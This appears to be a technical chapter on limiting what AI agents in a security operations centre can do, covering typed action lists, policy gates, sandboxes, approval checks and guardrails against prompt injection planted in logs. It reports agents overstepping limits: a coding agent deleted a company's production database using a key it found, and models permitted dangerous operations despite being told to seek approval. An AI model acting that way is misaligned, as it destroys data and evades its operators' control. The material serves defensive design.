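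Alert triage should be easier because alerts come from a known set of rules. The team can write one permission template per rule and let software fill in the machine and time. Noyan points out that an attacker who can influence the task description can get the classifier to grant too much access, and templates also avoid this weakness. The model shouldn't choose its own access either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more access than necessary over 30% of the time.

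### Widening access for one case

The refused query about other machines shows why a template needs a way to ask for more. The agent submits a request that lists the table, fields, machines and period it wants, and software outside the model handles it:

1. If a less revealing answer would do, the software offers that first. Here it could return the number of machines that contacted the address, without their names.
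2. If the agent still needs the names, an analyst approves or refuses the request.
3. After approval, the credential service issues a second key that covers only the extra records and expires after, say, 15 minutes. The agent's account and the template stay as they were.
4. If nobody answers in time, the alert goes to an analyst with the refused query attached.

The analyst should judge the request by the records it covers rather than by the agent's explanation, which planted text may have shaped. A limit on extensions per case is also wise, because one step from the workstation leads to its owner, the next to the owner's other devices, and a few more could cover most of the company.

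A refused search leaves a gap in the evidence, so the policy gate should not close an alert while a refusal is unresolved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrong denials, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks a limit prevents. If analysts approve the same extension in nearly every beaconing case, the template is too narrow, and its owner can add the records it covers after a review. In the same review, the owner can remove fields the agent hasn't used in months.

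## Restricting how the agent can change systems

Searching the SIEM doesn't change the network, but blocking the unknown address requires changing a firewall. Giving the agent a command line is the simplest way to let it do this, but also the most dangerous, because a command line accepts any command and the model bases what it writes partly on log fields that an attacker may have filled in.

In a safer design, the model returns an action request instead of writing commands. The request is a typed record that names one action from a fixed list and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software checks the request, fills in a command that an engineer prepared in advance, and runs it. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a SOC. XDR (extended detection and response) is software that watches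 individual machines and can act on them. The system's list has six actions: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, and run a script from a prepared template.

### From request to command

Suppose the agent wants to block the address that the accounts workstation keeps contacting. It returns this request:

```
case:     4127
action:   block_address
address:  203.0.113.45
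```

In the design of Koutidis and colleagues, software then does the following:

1. It looks for the action on the list. `block_address` is there, but a request for `run_command` would stop here.
2. It checks that the argument is a valid address and nothing else. Any text after the address could otherwise run as a second command.
3. It chooses the template for the machine's operating system and inserts the address. On Linux, for example, the template calls the machine's own firewall program.
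4. It checks the finished command. The program must be on a list of allowed programs, and the text must contain no destructive patterns or characters with a special meaning to the command line.
5. A small program on the target machine runs the command.

The fourth step can catch a faulty template or a gap in the address check. The system also caps the number of actions per cycle and enforces a delay before the same detection rule can trigger another action on the same target.

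An attacker who misleads the model can still influence which action it picks and which address it supplies, but not the wording of the command. This protection works only if the agent has no other way to reach the firewall. If it also has a command line or the firewall's password, it can bypass all the checks.

### A valid address that belongs to the name server

Some malware hides its messages in name lookups, the requests that turn a name such as example.com into an address. A workstation normally sends these lookups to the company's own name server, which passes them on. The logs therefore record the infected workstation contacting the name server, for example every ten minutes. An agent may correctly recognise this traffic as malicious and ask to block the company's name server.

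| Request | On the list? | Valid argument? | Allowed program? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 203.0.113.45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The firewall blocks the unknown address |
| Run a command the model wrote | No | | | Refused |
| Block an address with a second command after it | Yes | No | | Refused |
| Block an address, using a template that calls the wrong program | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
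| Block 10.0.0.53, the company's name server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Computers behind the firewall can no longer look up names |

The last request passes because the checks cover the form of the address and not what the address is for.

People make the same kind of mistake. In February 2025, an operator at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was responding to a report of a phishing site hosted on R2, the company's storage service. Instead of disabling that site's storage, the operator disabled the gateway for the whole service, and all R2 operations failed for 59 minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), the tool allowed the action because it did not recognise the company's own accounts. Staff found the cause after half an hour but could not reverse the action with their usual tool, because that tool relied on R2. A SOC could have the same problem if it blocks its own DNS server and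 the console for lifting the block has to look up the firewall by name.

Older blocking tools guard against this case with a list of addresses they must never block. OSSEC, an open-source intrusion detection system, puts the local machine and the site's own name servers on its list by default. Wazuh's *Additional information* page describes a similar setting. Koutidis and colleagues base their system on these two tools, but none of their three checks uses such a list. Vallabhaneni and colleagues propose simulating each action on a copy of the network first, partly to avoid quarantining the only working name server. The agent therefore needs rules that protect critical machines in addition to the argument checks.

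### Filtering planted instructions

Koutidis and colleagues also place a filter in front of the model. It is a proxy built with NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for screening a model's inputs and outputs. The SOC's software sends its requests to the proxy, which makes up to three model calls:

1. The first call judges whether the log text contains instructions from an attacker or only describes an attack. If it finds instructions, the proxy returns a refusal and the main model never sees the text.
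2. The main model analyses the incident.
3. The last call checks the answer for personal data and details of the network, such as internal addresses.

The test used 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 harmless log lines, and every call used the same 14-billion-parameter open model. The baseline was the model alone, given the same question about whether an input was hostile.

| | Bare model | With the proxy |
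|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs detected | 50 of 200 (25.0%) | 189 of 200 (94.5%) |
| Harmless lines wrongly blocked | 0 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Median delay | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |

The improvement is large, but the hostile inputs differ from those a SOC would most likely face. They came from three public collections of requests that a chatbot should refuse, placed inside web requests, system logs and login banners. In 50 of them, the researchers also disguised the text, for example with lookalike letters or an encoding. An attacker who wants an alert closed has no reason to ask for forbidden content and can instead leave a note saying the traffic belongs to an approved test. In Canale's simulation, such plausible cover stories misled models more than crude instructions did. The filter may well let the note through because it contains no instruction. The evaluation also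 didn't measure how often the model would have obeyed the planted text.

The delay is long because a harmless input goes through all three calls, and each takes much longer than the bare model's short answer. At 14 seconds each, 24,000 alerts a day would take about 94 hours of computing, which would require four machines like the one in the test running almost nonstop. Koutidis and colleagues consider the delay acceptable when a person approves each action anyway, but too long for tasks such as checking logins.

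The researchers tried two ways to reduce the delay. A set of fixed text patterns caught all 50 disguised inputs without a model call, but they had designed the patterns for the four disguises those inputs used. The patterns also left the median delay almost unchanged, because harmless inputs still went through the full proxy. A smaller model that passed only suspicious inputs to the proxy cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

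### The live exercise

Koutidis and colleagues then ran three simulated attacks against a working installation. The 54 alerts led to 41 action requests.

| Simulated attack | Alerts | Requests | What the model asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 | Block the attacker's address, which was correct |
| A program that gives the attacker remote control | 14 | 1 | Kill a process, but with the wrong target |
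| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 | Block the attacker's address, but never disable the account |

For the remote-control attack, the model took its target from another field of the alert instead of using the process number in the log. The argument check would have rejected the request because the value had the wrong form. The check would have allowed the request if the model had supplied the number of another running process.

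For the misused account, Koutidis and colleagues count the failure as contained because blocking an address is on the list. However, it was the wrong remedy because an attacker who knows the password could log in again from another address, and no check caught the mistake. The agent could have disabled the user instead, which is also on the list.

All 41 requests waited for manual approval and none ran, so the exercise shows only what the checks would have done. It also had no comparison in which the same model wrote its own commands. The 94.5% figure therefore measures only the filter, and the evidence for the fixed list is these 41 requests. The list's main benefit depends less on that evidence because it follows from the design. If the software works and the agent has no other way to run commands, the model cannot run one it wrote itself. However, 41 requests from three attacks are too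 few to show how often the model will pick the wrong action or target.

### A second fixed list, tested with real blocks

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) gives each agent a file that lists its permitted actions and the fields its final report must contain. The test used two agents, one assigned to beaconing and one to data theft, and each could request only a network block. These requests were carried out on a simulated company network under attack.

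In 13 of 18 trials, the agent's request passed the checks and the block contained the attack at the first machine, with no files stolen. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the software first called the model. In four trials, the software rejected the output because the final answer contained no valid report, and in one the agent decided not to act. All five trials ended with seven infected machines and four stolen files. Strict checks can therefore let an attack continue because of a formatting error. The trials used older models, and the newest, gpt-5.2, succeeded in all six of its trials. Constrained decoding should also prevent most formatting errors.

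One trial shows why a template should accept a port as well as an address. The infected machine exchanged normal monitoring traffic and the malware's beacon with the same address, but on different ports (numbered channels that separate services on one machine). The agent specified the address and the port, so the block stopped the beacon without cutting off monitoring. If the template had accepted only an address, the block would have stopped both.

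Barbieri and colleagues also propose checking that each target appears in the records the agent retrieved. They applied this check only after the runs, and every block passed. If it ran before each block, it would stop the agent from blocking an invented address. It would not protect the name server in the earlier example, because that server appears in the records. Every trial contained an attack, so the results don't show how often the agents would block harmless traffic.

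### Removing functions and limiting arguments

A team can also restrict the agent's existing tools. If the team most fears that the agent will delete a production database, Clinton recommends removing the delete function from its tools. A team can also let an agent that reads outside material draft emails but require a person to send them. Both measures take little work and are easy to understand. But an agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with an empty one, and Clinton warns that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line could use it to delete production resources.

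Removing whole functions does little to stop an attack that uses the same function as the task. In *Sapien*, a system from Google, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared lists of allowed tools with rules that also limit the arguments and order of calls. They assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent and tested whether the restrictions still left the attack a way to succeed. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, travel and banking tasks, the tool lists blocked 83 to 87% of attacks and the fuller rules blocked 93 to 95%. On a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks used the tools that the task required, the lists blocked 32.4% and the fuller rules 64.6%. Blocking the name server, whether through an attack or an error, resembles the attacks in the longer tasks because the agent needs the block function for its normal work.

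Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a well-known system of such rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. Forbidding rules take priority, and the software refuses any call that no rule allows. In simplified form, the rules for the workstation case might be:

```
forbid  block_address  when address is internal
allow   block_address  when address is in the alert for case 4127
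                       and duration <= 4 hours
allow   add_note       when ticket = 4127
```

The first rule would save the name server, unless the company uses one run by an outside provider.

Progent has a language model write the rules for each task and revise them as the agent learns more. A solver, software that reasons about logical formulas, compares the old and new rules. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any that would allow an additional call need approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of revisions needed it. The model can still be fooled, but this check prevents it from widening the agent's permissions unnoticed.

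Shi and colleagues report that Progent, with every revision approved automatically, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools that closely resembled the legitimate ones.

Another team, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), found a greater downside when they ran Progent on the banking part of AgentDojo with a smaller open model. Their paper, *NOMOS*, compares Progent with other defences, including their own.

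| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| A model picks the tools for each task | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| The NOMOS rules | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Yu and colleagues have a stake in the result, and 16 banking tasks are too few to be certain of the drawbacks, but their explanation for Progent's remaining failures is still useful. Three quarters of the failures came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. The rules came from the user's request, so they could not specify which account to pay. A SOC that tells its agent to "contain the beacon" has the same problem, because the address is in the logs and not in the request. As with reputation lookups, software rather than the agent should copy the address, in this case from the alert's destination field.

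The NOMOS rules come from a written policy and allow payments only to accounts that the user named or has dealt with before. No money reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attack runs the attacker got the agent to pay someone the user had paid before. Like the block on the name server, these payments broke no rules.

A team that has a model draft its rules also needs to test them. Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 37% of the drafted rules in an airline test and 13% in a retail test. One rule blocked all tools, including the login tools, until the user had logged in. They also replayed their rules on records of earlier runs to find rules that rejected legitimate work. A SOC can replay its rules on blocking actions that analysts have already approved. As with read permissions, it can write one set of argument rules for each detection rule instead of having a model write new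 ones for every case.

### Fixing the plan before reading the logs

Plan-then-execute designs also restrict the order of actions. A planner chooses every step before the agent reads any text an attacker could have written, and a separate component carries out the steps. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) argues that planted text then cannot add a step. It also recommends giving the executor only the tool for its current step, so that it cannot block anything during a search step.

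For the workstation, the plan could be to find the program behind the connections, check its signature, and request a block if the program is unsigned and the address has a bad reputation. An attacker could not use a log entry to add "disable the administrator's account" to this plan, but could still use one to change the data that passes between steps. *SPA* (2026) points out that such an attack needs no planted instruction. The agent can follow the intended steps exactly and still pay an account or block an address that the attacker chose.

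*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof for one version of this idea. By the time the agent first reads untrusted content, the system has permanently removed every tool that planted text could trigger. The proof assumes, among other things, that each planted instruction triggers a single call. Under its assumptions, an attacker learns only what the agent's normal work would also reveal. If the system removes the tools later, an attack can succeed before they are gone. The proof covers only leaks, not harmful actions that leak nothing, such as an incorrect block.

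The condition is also hard for a SOC to meet, because an alert may contain text written by the attacker. The agent would therefore have to lose access to the block function before it read its first alert. In practice, people would have to write the plan for each detection rule, and the model would only fill in values such as the program's name. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a similar compromise, in which a model extracts structured facts, and fixed rules then determine what is allowed.

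A fixed plan is close to a SOAR playbook and just as rigid. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest letting the planner revise a plan that fails, but a planner that has read the logs is again exposed to any text planted in them. Yu and colleagues cite drops in task completion of 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model, for CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted content away from the component that plans tool calls. A fixed plan therefore suits routine containment better than open-ended investigation.

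### When the needed action is not on the list

A short list of actions can also leave the agent with no useful response. For the malware that hides in name lookups, the right response is to have the name server refuse lookups for the attacker's domain. If the list offers only `block_address`, the closest action available would cut off the name server. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containment, and that repairs such as installing a patch or restoring an earlier configuration need a longer list or a person.

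*AgentSOC*'s list of actions includes ending a login session, reducing a user's privileges and requiring a second login factor. These actions fit a stolen account better than blocking an address does, but they would not stop a beacon that needs no login. A team should therefore build its list from the types of attack its agent will handle.

The list should also contain an action such as `needs_other_action`, which changes nothing and sends the case to an analyst with a short explanation. Otherwise an agent may choose the nearest permitted action or keep requesting one that the software refuses. In the tests by Tiffany and colleagues, agents that lacked a tool they treated as necessary sometimes retried until they reached a limit of 200. A SOC can set a much lower limit and send the case to an analyst after perhaps three refusals. The analyst keeps their usual tools, so the restriction delays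 the response but doesn't prevent it. If nobody is on duty at night, the delay could last hours, whereas the blocks in the *PocketAgents* trials took about a minute.

Adding a general action that runs any script would give the agent a command line again, even though it would avoid the delay. Tiffany and colleagues note that software can easily check the recipient and amount of a payment, but can't reliably determine what an arbitrary program will do. If analysts keep receiving the same request, an engineer can add one action for it, with its own template, argument checks and accountable person. For the name-lookup malware, this would be `block_domain`, with a check that rejects the company's own domains.

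## Preventing destructive actions

Checking the format of a request can't stop an agent from isolating the wrong machine, because the format is valid whichever machine the request names. For destructive actions, which delete data, stop a service or cut off access, a team also has to decide which targets are off limits. It can put these limits in the agent's prompt, for example "never isolate a server without approval", but the model may misread the instruction, lose track of it or follow text planted by an attacker instead. If the software that carries out the action enforces the limits, it will refuse a forbidden request whatever the model writes, provided the agent has no way around that software.

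### A production database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Notebookcheck, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had given it a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It needed a key to Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data, and found one in an unrelated file.

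The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane as saying that his company had created the key only to add and remove web domains. Nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reports that a single call deleted the database and all its volume-level backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

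Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that deletions made through the company's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but those made through its API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee told them in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Railway has since extended the window to API deletions.

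The agent did have safety rules, and Notebookcheck reports that it afterwards admitted to breaking every one. The admission says little about why it acted, because a model that has to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation either way. But the rules plainly didn't stop it. Several bars could have prevented the deletion or made it harmless:

- a key that covers only domains
- no keys in files that the agent can read
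- a delay before any deletion becomes final
- backups in a separate place, under a different key

PocketOS is one of many such cases. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software to control agents, and its count doesn't measure how often agents fail. Still, the cases suggest that ordinary error can cause serious damage.

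### Telling the model to seek approval

In the repeat-run experiment described earlier, Jing measured how well an instruction works by telling all three models in the prompt to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. Of 447 readable decisions on openly dangerous operations, 349 (78.1%) permitted the operation.

The 78.1% figure shows how often the models failed to refuse, which is a looser test than whether they obeyed. Jing's headline results count a request for approval as permission, even when the model was following the prompt by asking. The reasoning is that an agent working alone, or under an attacker's control, might grant its own request. One of the three models never refused anything, so it scored 100%, although it asked for approval in about a third of its answers across all cases. If a careful person had answered those requests, fewer dangerous operations would have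 gone ahead.

The instruction's effect also varied between models. For harmless operations, deepseek-v4.1-flash requested confirmation 62.7% of the time, compared with 28.0% for claude-opus-5. A team that relied on the prompt would have to remeasure its effect whenever it changed models.

### A gate and a sandbox

Jing then built a policy gate that sits between the agent and the operating system. It consists of 1,635 lines of Python and a file of 17 rules, both stored where the agent can't change them. The gate allows each operation, refuses it or asks a person. Jing assumed that an attacker controls everything the agent writes.

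The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 harmless tasks and 122 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the gate. Five of those attempts could not run on the test system, so the success rates below are out of 117.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Simple gate that checks the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
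| Full gate | 36 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| Full gate with an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The simple gate checks each command against its rules, but the same operation can be written in many ways, and the rules don't cover them all. The full gate also accepts typed action requests, refuses actions when one of its components fails, and logs each step. A version that accepted only typed requests let through 4 of the 18 attacks that could be written that way, but 18 attacks are too few to compare this result with the other rows.

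A sandbox works at a lower level. The operating system checks each change as a program tries to make it and refuses any outside a permitted folder, however the command is worded. The gate alone let through 30.8% of the attacks, and adding the sandbox cut that to 7.7%. The last two rows of the table differ only in the sandbox, so this drop is one of the cleaner results in the study.

However, the 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing reran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, on a relocated copy of the system. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, since the model had also predicted five successes among the rerun attacks, all different from the five that occurred. One of the successful attacks deleted a decoy file outside the permitted folder. The model had assumed that the sandbox blocked deletions wherever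 it blocked writes, but it blocked all writes there and only some deletions. A team should therefore test deletion separately. In a further comparison of 88 attacks with the sandbox on and off, 45 ran only when it was off, and none ran only when it was on.

The false refusals occurred because the gate and the sandbox had different boundaries. The gate permitted work in the agent's workspace and a temporary folder, while the sandbox permitted changes only in the current working folder. The gate approved all 54 harmless tasks, but the sandbox then refused six of them. (Jing's model had first refused 11, but five of those only read data and the real sandbox allows them.) Giving both layers the same boundaries should prevent most of these refusals.

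#### Comparing the gate with the prompt

To compare the prompt with the gate and sandbox as closely as possible, Jing took each model's majority decision over five runs. The most cautious model, claude-opus-5, permitted 53 of 59 attempts to get around the rules (89.8%) and failed to carry out 1 of 30 harmless tasks (3.3%). The gate and sandbox permitted 9 of 117 attempts (7.7%) and refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%).

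Jing calls this comparison directional: it shows which approach did better, but not by exactly how much. The models judged a sample of 150 cases, while the gate ran on the full benchmark. The gate also gave one decision per case instead of a majority of five. The models only judged operations proposed by someone else, whereas a working agent proposes its own.

These differences could hardly explain the gap between 89.8% and 7.7%. The prompt's apparent advantage on harmless tasks is much less certain because there were so few cases. The 95% confidence intervals for the true rate are about 1% to 17% for the prompt and 5% to 22% for the gate and sandbox.

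#### The equivalent for a firewall

All of Jing's tests ran on one Windows computer, but a SOC's most harmful actions happen on other systems. A sandbox on the agent's server can protect the files there, but it can't check whether a request sent over the network to a firewall is safe. The nearest equivalent is a limit in the target system. If the account used for isolation has no permission to isolate servers, a request to isolate one fails even when the gate has a bug. PocketOS lacked this limit, because its domain key could also delete volumes.

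### Rules for critical machines

Agent-Lock, Addington's system for SOCs, bases its rules on the machine that an action would affect. The company's inventory sorts machines into tiers, and Tier 0 holds those that everything else depends on, such as the domain controllers that check logins and permissions across a Windows network. In one of Addington's scenarios, an agent mistakes the load on a busy domain controller for illicit cryptocurrency mining and shuts it down, which prevents everyone in the organisation from logging in.

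The central rule blocks an action a when both parts of this condition hold:

a ∈ D and target(a) ∈ Tier 0

D is the set of disruptive actions, such as isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking a user or changing access rules. Agent-Lock adds several other rules:

- It treats any machine missing from the inventory as Tier 0.
- It limits how many disruptive actions the agent may take on each machine or account in a given period. If the agent attempts more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds, a person has to decide.
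- It blocks any series of actions that would cut the SOC off from its log collectors, the software that manages its machines, or the login system.
- On less critical machines, it allows a disruptive action only if the supporting evidence comes from a sufficiently trusted source.

The limit on actions per period is meant to prevent harm that accumulates across actions. An agent might isolate 30 ordinary workstations one at a time, each for a defensible reason, and stop a whole department from working. The rule on monitoring guards against containment actions that succeed but leave the SOC unable to see the network or undo them.

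#### The guarantee and its assumptions

Addington proves that if an attacker alters a single log record, the agent still can't disrupt a Tier 0 machine. The central rule depends only on the type of action and the target's tier. A false log entry can change the model's output but not the target's tier, so the rule still blocks the action.

The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. The inventory labels every Tier 0 machine correctly.
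2. Each action has only the effects that the system expects.
3. The attacker can alter at most one log record per decision, and can't alter the inventory or Agent-Lock itself.

This proof would still hold if the limit were looser than one log record. The central rule does not use the logs, so even a thousand false entries would make no difference as long as the inventory is sound.

The more important assumptions are that the inventory's labels are correct and current. Treating unknown machines as critical protects an unlisted server, but not a mislabelled one. If the inventory lists the accounts workstation as a spare when it now runs payroll, the central rule lets the agent isolate it. Agent-Lock copies the inventory every hour and may cache a machine's tier for another hour, so a correction could take about two hours to reach the gate.

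The second assumption fails when machines depend on each other in ways the system doesn't model. Suppose a domain controller runs as a virtual machine on a physical server labelled Tier 2. Shutting down the server also shuts down the domain controller, even though it doesn't appear in the request.

The choice of actions in D is just as important. Addington's examples of disruptive actions don't include blocking an address, so under the central rule alone, an agent could block the company's name server. A SOC that uses this design should therefore include blocking internal addresses in D.

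#### Trust in the evidence

Agent-Lock gives each log source and field a trust score t between 0 and 1, and updates it after each incident:

t_new = (1 − η) × t_old + η × y

Here y is 1 if the evidence led to a good outcome and 0 if it led to a bad one, and η sets how fast the score moves. Suppose η is 0.1 and a disruptive action requires a score of at least 0.8. A source with a score of 0.6 needs seven good outcomes in a row to qualify, and one bad outcome would then drop it below the threshold again.

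Addington proves that these updates can't weaken the protection of Tier 0, because the central rule doesn't use the score. Protection is weaker for other machines, where an attacker willing to let a few minor intrusions be detected could raise a field's score with true evidence and then put false evidence in that field. A fixed limit on the scores of fields that outsiders can write, such as the user agent, would prevent this.

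#### Fifty synthetic cases

Addington tested the design on 50 invented incidents, five times each. The incidents combine network data from a public dataset with made-up SIEM records. Twenty contain real threats, and 15 contain odd but harmless activity. The other 15 are hostile, with instructions planted in the logs or false records that implicate internal machines. The agent ran on GPT-4, now an old model.

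| | No guardrail | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid actions carried out on real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmful or incorrect actions, harmless cases | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmful or incorrect actions, hostile cases | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Checking only the format of requests barely helped, which is consistent with the earlier point that a valid request can have the wrong target. Agent-Lock's checks took 54 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the time the model takes to answer.

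The result of 0% on 15 hostile cases is encouraging, but the true rate on similar cases could be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). Addington tested only the checks on individual requests, not the limits on actions per period or the rule that keeps monitoring reachable, so only reasoning supports those two measures.

The trust check seems to have been the main defense against planted instructions. None of the 10 succeeded with the check in place, compared with 8 without it. That 8 is hard to reconcile with the 22% for an agent with no guardrail, unless it includes any instruction that worked in at least one of the five runs.

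### Isolating a workstation, then a domain controller

Suppose the agent concludes that the beacon from ACCT-WS-07 is malware and asks to isolate the machine. The table shows how rules like Agent-Lock's would treat that request and two others based on the same kind of evidence.

| Check | ACCT-WS-07 | Domain controller | Laptop missing from the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Ordinary | Tier 0 | Unknown, so Tier 0 |
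| Source of the evidence | Firewall records, trusted | Firewall records, trusted | Firewall records, trusted |
| Disruptive actions in the past hour | None | None | None |
| Monitoring and logins still reachable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Passes | Refused | Refused |

Agent-Lock would isolate the workstation at once. In a SOC that has just deployed its first agent, the request should still go to an analyst. The workstation should also stay connected to the SOC's management software while isolated, so that staff can lift the isolation remotely.

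If the domain controller really is infected, the refusal delays the response. The incident response lead can still isolate it with the usual tools, after checking that a second controller can take over the logins. A team could write that check into the rules and let the agent isolate one of two controllers, but a flat refusal is much easier to get right because it doesn't depend on the second controller working at that moment.

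An agent that treats unknown machines as critical can't isolate a laptop missing from the inventory. It also can't isolate an attacker's own device plugged into a meeting-room socket, since that won't be listed either. A SOC can reduce this problem by referring requests to isolate unlisted machines to an analyst instead of refusing them outright, and by keeping the inventory complete.

### Approval by a person

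An analyst decides whether to approve any action that the agent is not forbidden to take but may not take alone. The software must make sure that the action it runs is the one the analyst approved.

In Jing's first version, an approval covered the description of an operation but not the file that would run. Someone could get approval for a harmless file and then replace it. In a test of seven such switches, two deleted a decoy file. Jing then changed the gate to store a hash of the file at approval, and changed the program that runs the file to check the hash again just before execution. None of the seven switches worked after that. On the benchmark's 31 cases of tampering with approvals, adding the second check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

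An approval should also work only once. A later version of Jing's gate blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse an old approval. The gate blocked all of them once the program that carries out the action also marked the approval as used.

For the workstation, an approval could look like this:

```
case:      4127
action:    isolate_machine
target:    ACCT-WS-07, device ID 88213
duration:  4 hours
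approver:  tier-2 analyst on duty
expires:   10 minutes after approval
uses:      1
```

The software hashes the first four lines, so changing the target or the duration invalidates the approval. The device ID matters because network addresses get reassigned. The hash can't detect a change in the machine's role, so the gate should run its other rules again just before isolation.

If nobody answers a request, Jing's gate refuses it after a fixed time and records that no individual made the decision. This prevents an agent from treating silence as consent when it sends requests overnight. But a real attack overnight also continues until someone responds, so a SOC that relies on approvals needs a person on call.

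The approver has to be a person whom the software has authenticated. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can get around a separation of duties by approving each other's requests. The software should therefore not accept a chat message saying "approved" as approval.

#### Tired approvers

Even a well-protected approval step depends on the reviewer's attention. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* describes automation bias, the tendency of analysts to trust a machine's suggestion over their own judgement. A high volume of requests probably makes this worse. If 49 of every 50 requests are correct, an analyst who approves everything is right 98% of the time and works faster than one who checks each request.

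ASIS International proposes that people audit the rules that govern agents instead of individual actions. This scales better, but an audit can't stop an agent from wrongly isolating a system in the moment. Addington instead tries to limit how often analysts are interrupted without relaxing any safety rule. In practice, the gate refuses requests that no analyst should approve and allows those with little potential for harm, so analysts review only those that need judgement.

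The approval screen should show what the target machine does, who uses it, what depends on it, and the original log records. The analyst should rely on these rather than the agent's own summary, as with requests for wider read access. Jing notes that people can be persuaded but did not test whether an agent could talk a person into granting wider access, so the benchmark figures don't measure this weakness.

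### The case for acting faster

Some security leaders think that waiting for approval is the greater danger. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, telling a conference in March that a human in the loop is often too slow against an attack run by agents. Witts adds that a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) also argues for letting AI detect and fix threats at machine speed. Addington recognizes the problem too, because an agent that needs a review for every decision only makes recommendations.

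Canale tested the trade-off in the simulated company from the triage experiments. A simulator applied different response policies to the model's verdicts on alerts from a two-day run with 73 attacks. Under the first policy, a person reviewed every alert, with delays based on working hours. Under the second, a "malicious" verdict with at least 0.8 confidence immediately isolated the affected machine or account, a "benign" verdict closed the alert, and a person reviewed everything else.

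| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions a day | None | 16, of which 2 hit harmless activity |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast and saved 70 reviews a day, or nearly six hours of work at five minutes each. But it contained only about half as many attacks. The median times also cover different sets of attacks. If the 17 attacks contained automatically were more obvious, people might have contained them in less than 28.7 minutes.

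The automatic policy let the model close alerts as well as act quickly, so speed alone can't explain the missing attacks. Canale counts the attacks that the model closed among the downsides of automation. A SOC could instead isolate machines automatically after a confident "malicious" verdict but still send "benign" verdicts through the limits on closing. Canale did not test that combination, which should close fewer attacks by mistake but require more reviews.

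The comparison may overstate how well human reviewers perform. Canale describes a delay for the simulated reviewers but no error rate, and people who review 76 alerts a day will make mistakes.

Two of the 16 daily actions were wrong. In one case, the system isolated an engineer who was handling an incident. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced this to 1.3 wrong actions out of 14 a day, which was only a slight improvement.

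In a real company, the share of wrong actions could be far higher. The simulation had 49 attacks a day, and 14 of the daily actions hit real attacks. If a company of the same size faced one attack a week and the same amount of harmless activity that looks like an attack, there would still be two wrong isolations a day, but only about one correct one every 24 days. Roughly 98% of automatic isolations would then hit innocent staff. This estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way when attacks are rare, but even a much better model would have trouble keeping the share of wrong isolations low.

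If a breach takes thirty seconds, even containment after 8.9 minutes comes too late. Limits that are already in place, such as separate networks and narrow permissions, work without anyone having to react.

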